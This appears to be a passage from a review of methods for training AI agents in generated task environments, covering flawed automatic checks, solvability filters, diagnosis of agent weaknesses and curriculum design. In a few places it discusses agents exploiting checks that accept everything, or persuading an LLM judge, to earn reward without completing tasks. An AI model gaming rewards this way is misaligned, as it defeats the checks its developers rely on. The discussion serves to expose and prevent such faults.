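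A check that compares every field can fail correct attempts. Wang and colleagues replayed 2,572 failed attempts at the banking benchmark and found tasks that a correct agent could not pass. In eight tasks, the tool for closing an account saved an optional reason in the database. The reference solution gave no reason, so an agent that gave one failed. Other correct attempts failed because the agent wrote the current time in a different format. Wang and colleagues corrected these faults before comparing their agents. *StateForge* (2026) gives credit for required changes to the state and penalises unintended ones, without prescribing a sequence of calls, but it still needs a correct list of the required changes.

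A checking script can ignore a field that doesn't matter, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the different ways of solving the task. Language models are not yet good at this. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write scripts for 222 tasks and tested the scripts on hidden solutions, some correct and some wrong. Scripts from the best model overall, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4 per cent of the correct solutions and rejected 94.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Every model's scripts were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. On tasks that depend on the state of a service, the scripts accepted only 27.7 per cent of correct solutions on average.

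In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a script to check solutions against a list of permitted tools, but the list left out a harmless query about past disputes. The script rejected all nine correct solutions because they all used that query. The model had tried the script on its own solution, which also lacked the query, and submitted the script without confirming that it accepted any correct solution.

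These results may be too pessimistic for *Agent-World*, which shows the model a solution and its answer before asking for a script. That should make scripts more likely to accept the reference solution. But it could also lead the model to treat incidental features of that solution, such as the order of a list, as requirements.

Better instructions help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues told the model exactly what evidence its check would receive, gave it a searchable library of unstated rules, and added principles such as making each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong attempts. They measured agreement with official checks on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On τ²-Bench, agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model, but they had developed the method partly on those tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line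 jobs they added later, agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best ordinary agent.

Checks written by people also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a review in which 93 developers flagged 61.1 per cent of 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench for having tests that could reject valid solutions.

For tasks from its tool graph, *Agent-World* uses a language model as judge, with the rubric as its guide. One published example concerns a customer who wants to return several products. The rubric requires that the items come from a delivered order, that the refund go to the payment method the customer confirmed, that the order's status change to "return requested", and that the returned items be exactly the ones the customer chose. The project's reward for an attempt *y* at a task *x* is

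r(x, y) = I[ (1/n) Σⱼ I(Judge(x, y, rⱼ)) = 1 ] for tasks from the tool graph

r(x, y) = I[ Execute(V(y, a)) ] for tasks solved by a program

The function I equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the first line, the judge decides whether the attempt meets each of the *n* criteria *r*ⱼ. The average of those decisions must be 1, so an attempt earns the reward only if it meets every criterion. In the second line, the checking script *V* compares the attempt, or the database it left behind, with the reference answer *a*.

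Because an attempt must meet every criterion, small errors by the judge add up. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of check, compared 180 of a judge's decisions on single criteria with human assessments and found agreement in 169, or 93.9 per cent. If a judge recognised each satisfied criterion 93.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a perfect attempt only 78 per cent of the time on a task with four criteria, and 53 per cent of the time on a task with ten. Requiring every criterion does help prevent wrong acceptances, since an attempt that breaks two criteria passes only if the judge misses both.

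The return shows how much depends on what a check examines:

| Attempt | Database comparison | Script that reads the database | Judge with the rubric above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the right return and saves a harmless note with it | Fails | Passes if the script ignores notes | Passes |
| Announces the return but never submits it | Fails | Fails | Fails if the judge studies the tool results |
| Refunds the right account without asking the customer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
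| Makes the right return but tells the customer the wrong amount | Passes | Passes | Passes, because no criterion covers it |

*VeriCUA* (2026) compared generated checks with a judge model on tasks in phone and desktop applications. The generated checks were slightly more accurate, at 82.4 per cent against 78.4 per cent on the phone and 75.9 per cent against 73.4 per cent on the desktop. Both methods accepted between 15 and 28 per cent of failed attempts as successes, depending on the method and the device. *VeriCUA*'s own method inspects the application before writing its checks and can leave an attempt undecided. It accepted 7.7 per cent of failed attempts on the phone and 13.9 per cent on the desktop, but left about a fifth of all attempts undecided. This could suit training, because the system can discard undecided attempts.

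*Agent World Model* checks attempts with both code and a judge model. The code compares the database before and after the attempt, and the judge reads that comparison along with the record of the run. The judge can report an error in the environment as well as an error by the agent, which is useful in generated services, where a correct attempt may fail because a tool timed out. But the judge makes the final decision, so a persuasive account by the agent could outweigh the evidence in the database. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this. Their rule seems safer for a service with reliable tools, since an agent in training has many chances to discover what persuades a judge.

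### What the solvability filter removes

*Agent-World* keeps a task only if a trial agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no successes and exactly one success. The table also gives the chance that eight attempts by an agent with the same success rate would form a mixed group, which GRPO can learn from.

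| Success rate | Task survives the filter | Eight attempts form a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 8% | 57% |
| 20% | 26% | 83% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 34% |

The filter removes nearly all the tasks that are beyond the trial agent, whether they are impossible or just difficult. It also removes about three quarters of the tasks that the trial agent solves 20 per cent of the time, although these would be very useful to an agent of equal ability. It keeps tasks that are too easy to teach such an agent much, but this is less of a problem if the trial agent is stronger than the agent in training, because a task that is easy for the first may be about right for the second. *ProgAgent* (2026) also sets an upper limit, keeping only tasks with a success rate above zero and below 80 per cent, which left 215 of its 250 candidates.

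The *Agent-World* tasks that passed this filter are harder than it would suggest. When the researchers gave Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong commercial model, ten attempts at each task, it solved most of them only once and some not at all. A model with a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve only about 5 per cent of tasks once or never. The project may have made tasks harder after filtering them. Another possible explanation is that some tasks have wrong reference answers. The filter for tasks from the tool graph requires the trial agent to reach "a consistent answer" at least twice. If that means only that two answers agree with each other, a task with a wrong reference answer could pass, and better agents would keep failing it.

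A filter that counts successes using the task's own check can't detect when that check is consistently wrong. In the food-delivery example, a trial agent that adds up spending by name, as the reference program does, gets the same wrong answer. If it does so in two of five attempts, the filter keeps the task, and training rewards the mistake. A check that accepts everything is worse, since the trial agent passes all five times.

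The filter can even increase the proportion of such checks. Suppose that 10 per cent of new tasks have a check that accepts everything, and that the trial agent solves each of the other tasks on 20 per cent of its attempts. All the faulty tasks pass the filter but only 26 per cent of the sound ones do, so the faulty share rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The agent in training can then exploit those checks to earn rewards without completing the tasks.

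The filter works much better against checks that reject every solution to a task, because the trial agent can never pass them. Such checks seem to be common. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, they caused between 88 and 96 per cent of the wrong rejections, depending on the model. A filter would remove those tasks, though some computation would be wasted. The checks behind the other wrong rejections accept some correct solutions and reject others, so their tasks can pass the filter and teach the agent that a valid method is wrong.

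Manual audits have found faults that automatic tests missed. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined a random sample of 20 generated environments and found faults in six. One had a wrong expected value, and the other five had unclear output formats, such as a check that required particular spacing the instructions didn't mention. Because the sample is so small, the true share of environments with these faults could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

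Before it measures difficulty, *ProgAgent* has a separate agent write its own solution and look for inconsistencies between the request, the tools and the check. This could expose the error with the two customers called Li Wei, unless that agent makes the same mistake. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a check on several different valid solutions.

Trying solutions that should fail also helps. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tests whether an agent could pass a task by replaying public output. Without that test, the pipeline produced 3,252 tasks, of which 9.9 per cent had a wrong reference output or allowed a shortcut. With it, the pipeline produced 3,000 tasks, and the researchers' audit found neither fault in any of them.

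## How the agent's weaknesses are found

A failed check shows that an attempt went wrong, but often not where. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system from Stanford University, describes a case in which a customer wanted an economy seat on a flight. The search tool returned each flight with a list of prices by cabin class. The agent misread which price was for economy, calculated the wrong total, and then got repeated payment errors. The mistake to correct is the misread price, but someone who read only the end of the record might conclude that the agent can't handle payments.

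An agent's weaknesses are hard to diagnose, partly because an agent can fail without raising an error, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The records of its attempts are also long. In *Agent-World*, one attempt can run to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that language models can be unreliable judges of long records.

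To make the judge's job easier, a method called AgentRx has a model write down conditions that a correct run should meet, test every step against them, and pass the results to the judge. The training systems described here mostly look for mistakes that recur across many attempts, so misreading one record does less harm, unless the model misreads similar records in the same way.

### Ranking services in an arena

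*Agent-World* begins each round by testing the agent in an arena of 100 services, five picked at random from each of its 20 categories. It writes new tasks for each service with the same methods it uses for training tasks. Because the tasks are new, repeating what worked on old ones can't mask the agent's weaknesses.

The diagnosis agent, GPT-OSS-120B, has a Python interpreter and search tools. Besides the error statistics and the descriptions of the services, it receives a record of each failed task, with the request, the criteria, the full conversation, the reasons for failure, and the number of successful and failed calls to each tool. Its instructions are to find the root cause of each failure, rank the weakest services, and write guidelines for new tasks in each of them. The guidelines describe abilities the trained agent lacks, such as updating a record correctly. According to *Agent-World*,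 early rounds mainly fixed basic errors in unfamiliar services, and later rounds dealt with failures in long, complex tasks. The paper gives no counts to support this and doesn't test whether the diagnosed root causes were correct.

The ranking could be quite noisy. *Agent-World* doesn't state how many tasks each service gets, but suppose each gets ten and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task. By chance alone, about five of the 100 services would have two successes or fewer, and they would look like the agent's weak points. A service can also rank as weak because its new tasks happen to be harder. Reading the failure records should correct some of these errors, since unrelated mistakes suggest bad luck more than a weakness.

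Organising the guidelines by service can also hide a weakness that spans several services. An agent that never checks whether an update worked will fail in many services, and the diagnosis may list this habit separately for each one instead of as a single weakness.

### Comparing failures with successes

A mistake that appears in most failures may be just as common in successes, in which case correcting it probably won't help much. The diagnosis agent in *Agent-World* can't check for this because it receives detailed records only of failures. Kang and colleagues base their method on comparing failures with successes.

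They define a capability as one or more actions that are necessary for success on some of a service's tasks. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent has to find the right customer's record. A language model reads successful and failed attempts and writes a list of candidate capabilities, each with a fixed name and description. It then goes through every attempt and labels each capability as not needed, needed and present, or needed and lacking. The labels give two error rates:

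error rate in failures = failures lacking the capability / failures needing it

error rate in successes = successes lacking the capability / successes needing it

The gap is the error rate in failures minus the error rate in successes. Coverage is the share of all failures in which the agent lacked the capability. The system keeps a capability if its gap is at least 0.20 and its coverage at least 0.10.

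Suppose an agent fails 60 tasks. In 40 of them it needed to check the company's rules before acting, and in 28 of those 40 it didn't, so its error rate on failed tasks is 28/40 = 0.70. It also needed to check the rules in 50 successful attempts and didn't in 10, which gives an error rate of 0.20. The gap between the two rates is 0.50 and the coverage is 28/60 = 0.47, so the system keeps this capability. The table adds two more invented candidates.

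| Capability | Lacking / needed in failures | Lacking / needed in successes | Gap | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the rules before acting | 28 / 40 | 10 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | Keep |
| Confirm each change with the customer | 35 / 50 | 35 / 50 | 0 | 0.58 | Drop, gap too small |
| Convert time zones | 4 / 5 | 0 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.07 | Drop, coverage too low |

If the system counted mistakes only in failures, not confirming changes would rank first. Comparing failures with successes rules it out, because the agent skips this step just as often when it succeeds.

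The example also shows a problem with the definition. If a capability is necessary for success, every successful attempt that needed it must have it, so the error rate in successes must be zero. For the 10 successes without a rule check, either the model mislabelled the attempts or the check wasn't necessary. The second explanation is quite plausible, since an agent that cancels bookings without reading the rules will get the right result whenever the customer happens to be entitled to a cancellation.

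The gap measures how closely a missing capability is associated with failure, which can be misleading. An attempt that goes wrong early may also end early, so the model will label later steps as missing even though their absence didn't cause the failure. Kang and colleagues also don't mention hiding the outcome from the model that assigns the labels. If the model is given the outcome, it may be more likely to label capabilities as missing in failed attempts.

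In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, the method found four main weaknesses:

- *Structured data reasoning*: the agent misread records returned by tools, as with the economy fare.
- *Multi-step task completion*: a customer asked the agent to cancel two bookings and change a third. The agent cancelled one, offered further help, and never did the rest.
- *Precondition verification*: the agent cancelled a basic economy ticket that the customer had bought 14 days earlier without insurance, although the airline's rules didn't allow it.
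- *Tool-calling precision*: the agent sent a refund to a gift card when the customer had paid by credit card.

The weaknesses depend on the tasks. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools include phone settings, the same method found that the agent guessed dates from raw timestamps instead of using the conversion tool, and that it gave up after permission errors, such as when low battery mode prevented it from turning on Wi-Fi. However, stopping to report a problem is sometimes the right response.

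Kang and colleagues ran the τ²-Bench analysis 10 times. Structured data reasoning, multi-step task completion and precondition verification came up in all 10 runs, and tool-calling precision in eight. Other candidates, such as numerical reasoning, came up much less often.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' description of the repeated analysis leaves out the step that discovers the candidates. If the 10 runs shared one list of candidates, the test shows that the model labels attempts consistently, but not that it would discover the same weaknesses from scratch. The runs could also agree because the model made the same mistake each time.

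*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), which trains navigation agents, relies less on a model's labels. A language model compares successful and failed runs, proposes a measurable factor that might explain the difference, and writes a Python function to calculate it. The system tests each function on the full set of runs and discards the functions that fail. In a booking service, a similar function could check whether the agent looked up the fare rules before each cancellation. It would be much harder to write one that detects when an agent has given in to a persistent customer.

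### Failure types that emerge during training

Wang and colleagues look for this kind of mistake. When some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, their system gives a diagnosis model, Kimi-K3, one of the failed attempts, along with the correct actions and the agent's past results on the task. In each round, Kimi-K3 sorts the failures into at most six types, without a fixed list of categories. It describes each type by the situation that triggers the mistake, the correct behaviour, the agent's behaviour and the rule involved. The system also gives it the types from recent rounds, so it can reuse a name when a mistake recurs.

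In the banking service, Kimi-K3 found 47 failure types in 29 rounds. The most frequent included these:

- A customer pushes for an account they aren't eligible for, and the agent opens it anyway.
- A customer miscalculates their cash back and claims to have been underpaid. The agent backs down and files a dispute, although nothing in the records supports it.
- A customer asks for a review of every transaction on four cards, and the agent disputes only some of the errors.

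Kang and colleagues would probably label the failure with the ineligible account as a lack of precondition verification, which leaves out the pressure from the customer. An agent could learn to check eligibility with polite customers and still give in to a pushy one, so the more specific description is a better guide for writing tasks.

But a specific description may rest on little evidence. Each round covers 128 attempts in groups of eight, so Kimi-K3 receives at most 16 failures per round. The maximum over 29 rounds is 464, or about ten for each of the 47 types, and the real number must be lower because many groups aren't mixed. If each failure belonged to only one type, at most ten types could reach the 10 per cent coverage that Kang and colleagues require.

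Broad categories can group together failures with different causes. *ProbeAgent* sorted 961 failures both into eight fixed categories and into narrower groups based on their causes. The category for incomplete work contained 264 failures from 163 groups. Some agents planned a tool call but never made it, while others did the work but stopped before saving the file. An exercise that corrects one of these habits may do nothing for the other, and "multi-step task completion" could easily cover both. However, the narrow groups averaged fewer than two of these failures each, so many of them may reflect the details of a single task more than a general weakness in the agent.

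Repeating the diagnosis during training can reveal mistakes that a single diagnosis would miss. One example is the audit of cash-machine fees that led Kimi-K3 to write the task with the duplicate $3 fee. The agent passed only one of its first eight attempts at the audit. After training on the new task, it passed five of eight and then four of eight. From round 18, Kimi-K3 found that the agent was making a different mistake in the original audit, miscounting one account's free withdrawals. The earlier failures may have hidden this weakness. Kang and colleagues diagnose the agent once, before training, so they would have missed it.

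Kimi-K3 had found 26 types of weakness by round 10, 41 by round 20, and all 47 by round 26. Discoveries may have slowed because the agent had fewer weaknesses left to find, or because the training tasks had fewer new situations that could expose them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether diagnosis helps by having Kimi-K3 write new tasks without seeing how the agent had failed. After step 15, about half of the groups on these tasks were mixed, compared with 57 to 69 per cent when Kimi-K3 had a diagnosis. The final score without a diagnosis was no better than with ordinary GRPO. The diagnoses therefore seem to contain useful information, though this doesn't show that each one identifies the true cause of a failure.

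### Testing a diagnosis on new tasks

*ProbeAgent* tests an explanation for a failure by using it to predict new failures. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report, and the explanation is that it stops once it has finished the calculation. The system writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, such as a database query whose result the agent must save in another format. The same agent tries each sibling three times, and a language model judges whether it makes the same mistake. The system classes the mistake as a recurring behaviour if it appears in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings.

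The researchers tested 119 explanations, 94 of them on three or more siblings. Of those 94, the predicted mistake didn't recur in any sibling for 48 and recurred in some for 26, while only 20 met the criterion. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent makes that mistake regularly.

An explanation that fails this test may still be right. An agent that makes a mistake in one attempt out of five has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding it nine times in a row. The siblings may also have changed something that mattered. The agents were mostly large, capable models, and the smaller models in self-evolving environments may repeat their mistakes more regularly.

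New training tasks can serve as a rough version of this test because they recreate the suspected trigger with different customers and records. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on 36 tasks built from failure types. As the diagnoses predicted, the agent failed at least one of its first eight attempts on 34 of them. Some of those failures may have had other causes, though, since the researchers didn't report whether the agent made the predicted mistake.

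### What diagnosis misses

Diagnosis can only find weaknesses in situations that the tasks create. The arena in *Agent-World* covers all 20 categories but only 5 per cent of the services. In the written description, the system chooses new services each round, but in the pseudocode the arena stays the same throughout. If the pseudocode is right, diagnosis never covers the other 95 per cent. The tasks also cover only a narrow range of what can happen within a service, and those built from tool graphs seldom require the agent to refuse.

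Kang and colleagues can find only weaknesses that the target service's own tasks expose, and their coverage threshold removes the rare ones. The threshold excludes a mistake that causes 3 per cent of failures, even if the mistake is closing the wrong customer's account. Wang and colleagues address this problem by having Kimi-K3 propose situations based on rules that no training task has used, but they allow only one such task every three rounds.

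Failures that the check misses are harder to deal with because they look like successes. The banking check examines only the final database, so an agent that explains a fee wrongly but makes the right changes passes, and its mistake can't become a failure type. Kimi-K3 does read a successful attempt when the agent has mastered a task, but it is instructed to describe what the agent now gets right and how to make the task harder, not to check whether the success was genuine. *Agent-World* can catch a wrong explanation if a task's rubric has a criterion for it, but its diagnosis agent receives no records of attempts that passed.

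Missed failures shrink the gap in Kang and colleagues' comparison. Suppose that the 10 successes without a rule check in the earlier example were really failures that the success check had missed. The correct error rates would be 38/50 = 0.76 in failures and 0/40 = 0 in successes, so the gap would be 0.76 instead of 0.50. Such errors could put a less pronounced weakness below the threshold. People could find faults in a success check by reading the successes that lack a supposedly necessary capability, but Kang and colleagues don't use them this way.

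Such faults are common in newly generated tasks. *ProbeAgent* has a separate model review each task before an agent tries it. In 39 per cent of 1,451 rounds of building and revising tasks, the reviewer found a shortcut that would earn the reward, and in 22 per cent it found a check that didn't evaluate the requested outcome. Running the reference solution and an agent that does nothing can't reveal these shortcuts, because neither uses them.

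A broken task leads the diagnosis to blame the agent for something it did correctly. In one task from the banking benchmark, a customer wanted the savings account with the highest interest that also refunded cash-machine fees. The reference solution ruled out the Gold Account because of an incorrect note in the task that it refunded no fees. According to the bank's documents, the account refunded up to $30 a month, and it paid more interest than the reference choice. An agent that correctly chose the Gold Account was marked as failing, and a diagnosis model that relied on that result would report that the agent ignores customers' requirements.

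The solvability filter in *Agent-World* removes many broken tasks, but the diagnosis instructions tell the model to find a root cause for every failure and don't mention setting aside any broken tasks that remain. This could distort the ranking of services. If the agent solves 60 per cent of the sound tasks in a service but 30 per cent of the service's tasks are impossible, it scores 42 per cent there. It appears weaker in that service than in one where every task is sound and it scores 50 per cent. The system then writes more tasks for the faulty service, using the same tools that may have made the earlier tasks impossible.

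Kang and colleagues compare failures with successes, which partly protects their method from broken tasks. If the agent uses every capability a broken task requires but still fails, the attempt counts as a failure with those capabilities present, so it doesn't make the agent look weaker. This protection disappears if the labelling model relies on the task's faulty check and marks a capability as lacking.

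Wang and colleagues do the most to deal with broken tasks. Before training, they corrected the known faults in the banking benchmark, including the Gold Account task. During training, Kimi-K3 can set aside a failure if the simulated customer gave wrong information or ended the conversation early, or if the reference solution is inconsistent. When the agent has never solved a task, Kimi-K3 must judge whether the agent or the task is at fault. Its instructions list signs of a broken task, such as a reference value that contradicts the records or a request that could refer to either of two identical transactions. But Kimi-K3 also plays the customer and writes the new tasks, so it is often judging its own work. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it found the task at fault.

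## How new tasks are matched to the agent's ability

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a useless task. If an agent gives in to insistent customers, it may always pass a new task with a mildly insistent one and never pass a task with a relentless one. GRPO learns only from mixed groups, so the difficulty has to be right as well as the subject. For eight independent attempts with success rate *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

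1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

The target is wide, because this chance is at least 83 per cent for any success rate from 20 to 80 per cent.

The training method determines how much is contributed by a mixed group, meaning one with both successes and failures. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squared advantages in a mixed group of eight always add up to 8, however many attempts succeed. The expected sum is therefore proportional to the chance of getting a mixed group. Wang and colleagues skip this division, so their expected sum is 7*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This sum falls faster as *p* moves towards 0 or 1.

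| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | *p*(1 − *p*), relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 64% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 36% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 8% |

### Regret and replay

Researchers who train agents in mazes and video games faced this problem earlier. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a designer program that sets an environment's free parameters, such as the position of the walls in a maze, to suit the current agent. Placing walls at random rarely produces a real maze. Rewarding the designer when the agent fails produces mazes whose goal the agent cannot reach.

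Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret:

regret = antagonist's return − agent's return

The return is the total reward from an attempt. The regret is zero in an impossible maze, where both agents get nothing, and in a maze that both solve equally well. The designer is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't yet solve reliably. In practice, both agents make several attempts, and the designer's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average. If the antagonist reaches the goal at least once, for a return of 1, and the agent reaches it in one attempt out of four, the regret is 0.75. As the agent learns to solve simple mazes, the designer has to build harder ones.

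Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable maze, provided that such a policy exists and returns divide clearly into successes and failures. True regret is the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance, but the estimate compares the agent only with the antagonist, which is another learner. When neither can solve a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, so the designer earns no reward for building it.

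*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) chooses among existing game levels instead of designing new ones. During training, a network predicts the agent's future reward, and the system scores each level by the average size of the network's errors during the agent's latest attempt. The errors should be small on hopeless levels, where the network reliably predicts failure, and larger on levels the agent is just learning to solve. The system ranks the levels by score and, in the simplest version, replays them with probability proportional to 1/rank, so three levels would have probabilities of 55, 27 and 18 per cent. It mixes in a second distribution that favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark.

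PAIRED can create new levels but adapts slowly, while level replay adapts quickly but can only reuse levels the agent has already met. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines them, using PAIRED to build levels and replay to choose when to revisit them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED itself so that it performed as well as replay-based methods, partly by rewarding the designer and both agents for keeping their choices varied.

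None of these methods measures true regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the scores usually used in level replay as heuristics, and *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) studies how to improve such approximations. One weakness is that prediction errors can stay large when there is nothing to learn. For example, if a simulated customer hangs up at random, practice cannot make the outcome predictable.

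Wang and colleagues choose among their generated tasks with a simpler rule, for which they cite *No Regrets*. The chance of choosing a task is proportional to *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the agent's success rate on the task over the last two groups of attempts, with one success and one failure added. A task the agent passed in 14 of 16 attempts has *p̂* = 15/18 and is 56 per cent as likely to be chosen as an untried task, whose *p̂* is 1/2. The rule needs no antagonist or prediction network, but it would also favour the task in which the customer hangs up at random, because the agent would pass it about half the time.

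### Four ways to write the next task

Choosing well among existing tasks doesn't help once they are all too easy or too hard, so Wang and colleagues also use the results to decide what to write next. Their system counts a task as mastered when every attempt in a group succeeds, and as never solved after at least two full groups without a success. Everything else is partly solved. The system has a separate way of writing new tasks for each of these cases, and a fourth that doesn't start from an existing task:

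- *Harder variants of mastered tasks.* Kimi-K3 keeps the deciding rule and makes the mistake more tempting. In one task, the agent had to work out a savings rate from several bonuses. In the harder variant, only a balance of at least $10,000 earns the better base rate. The account falls short of that for half the month, but the customer still demands the better rate throughout.
- *Easier variants of unsolved tasks.* Kimi-K3 isolates the step at which the agent fails. In one task, a customer had locked a debit card with wrong PINs and wanted it unlocked. The agent should have refused, closed the card and ordered a new one, but it wrongly promised free express shipping and a free premium design. In the easier variant, the customer asks only for a replacement card.
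- *New tasks from partial failures.* Kimi-K3 takes a failure type from a partly solved task and writes a new customer and records that invite the same mistake. This path also covers tasks the agent seems to have forgotten, where a whole group fails after the agent passed at least half of a recent one.
- *Exploration of unused rules.* Kimi-K3 looks for company rules that no training task has used and invents a situation in which the agent might break one.

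Once the agent masters an easier variant, the agent gets a harder version of that variant, which leads it back towards the original task. Each task can have only one easier and one harder variant, and no generated task can be more than four steps from its original.

The system classifies tasks from few attempts, so it sometimes misclassifies them. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success passes all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. If the task is a generated one, the system then stops using it, although the next group of attempts might well have included both successes and failures. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success has a 19 per cent chance of failing 16 attempts in a row. This error does less harm, because the system tries unsolved generated tasks up to two more times.

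### Dividing the work among the four paths

Some paths produce useful tasks more often than others, and this changes as the agent learns. Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing effort among options with unknown and possibly changing payoffs. A generated task counts as a hit once it produces a mixed group. It counts as a miss if it first produces a group that passes every attempt, or two groups without a mix. For path *k*, with *h* hits and *m* misses among its last 30 such results, the estimated hit rate and the share of new tasks are

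*r*ₖ = (*h*ₖ + α) / (*h*ₖ + *m*ₖ + 2α)

*P*(*k*) = (1 − ε) · *r*ₖ / Σⱼ *r*ⱼ + ε / *K*

Here *K* is the number of paths that can build a task in the current round. Wang and colleagues set α to 2, which adds two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses, so that a path with no history starts at 0.5. They set ε to 0.1, which divides a tenth of the work equally among the paths, so that a path can recover after a run of misses. The table applies the formulas to an invented record.

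| Path | Hits | Misses | Estimated hit rate | Share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial failures | 8 | 2 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 33.9% |
| Easier variants | 3 | 3 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 24.5% |
| Harder variants | 2 | 6 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 17.2% |
| Exploration | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 24.5% |

The estimated rates add up to 2.05, so the share for partial failures is 0.9 × 0.71/2.05 + 0.1/4 = 0.339. In rounds when exploration can't be used to build a task, *K* is 3 and the remaining paths get about 45, 32 and 23 per cent. The rule shifts work gradually, since a path with twice the hit rate of another gets at most twice its share.

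These are the actual results in the banking service after 45 training steps:

| Path | Tasks trained | At least one mixed group | First group all passed | First group all failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial failures | 36 | 28 (78%) | 2 | 8 |
| Easier variants | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2 | 6 |
| Harder variants | 22 | 11 (50%) | 7 | 4 |
| Exploration | 6 | 4 (67%) | 2 | 0 |

Partly solved tasks are already about the right difficulty for the agent, so new tasks modelled on them often are too. When a task is too hard or too easy, Kimi-K3 has to estimate how much to change it. Its easier variants were often still too hard, and its harder ones too easy. The samples are small, though, and with 14 tasks the true rate for easier variants could be anywhere from about 29 to 82 per cent. The allocation rule still responded to the difference, giving 43 of 78 jobs to partial failures between rounds 10 and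 29.

The generated tasks produced mixed groups more often than the original tasks, at 63.9 versus 59.1 per cent in banking, 77.5 versus 60.2 in retail, and 73.3 versus 44.8 in airline. The difference was largest in airline, where the original tasks matched the agent's ability least well.

A hit doesn't prove that a task is sound or that the agent learned from it. A group can have mixed results because the simulated customer behaves erratically or because the check rejects some correct solutions. The allocation rule would then give more work to the path that produced the faulty task.

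### A simulator trained to set the difficulty

Wang and colleagues steer the task-writing model with instructions and never train it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train it alongside the agent, and both start from the same model with 7 billion parameters. The task writer, which they call the simulator, produces a batch of variations on a seed task, including the reference answers or other checks. If the agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of the batch, the simulator's reward is

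exp(−β(*p̂* − 0.5)²)

The reward peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly it falls on either side. The system then trains the simulator to imitate its own past batches, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It discards batches with success rates below 40 or above 60 per cent. This filter probably matters more than the shape of the reward curve. If β were 10, a batch at 40 per cent would still have 91 per cent of the weight of one at 50 per cent.

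Guo and colleagues prove that, with enough attempts, this reward correctly ranks types of task by how close they are to the target. The chance of an error is at most 4 exp(−(2/9)*d*²*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts at each type and *d* is the difference between the two types' distances from the target. For types with true success rates of 50 and 20 per cent, *d* is 0.3, and the bound falls below 5 per cent only after about 220 attempts at each. Errors may be rarer in practice, but for small batches the bound is too loose to rule them out with much confidence.

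In the experiments, the agent's success rate on simulated tasks rose from 14 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent and stayed there for most of training. Part of that rise must reflect the agent's improvement, because the required answers also grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which suggests that the tasks became harder. In the most useful comparison, the full method did 12.3 per cent better than a version whose simulator kept writing new tasks but received no training. The full method also scored 0.458 in validation on BFCL, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set with about 3.3 times as much data, written by the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

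Across five benchmarks, the agent's average score rose from 33.0 to 53.6 per cent. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, where the score rose from 14.2 to 54.5 per cent. But Guo and colleagues scored ALFWorld one step at a time and BFCL one turn at a time, so these results don't show that the agent can finish a whole task.

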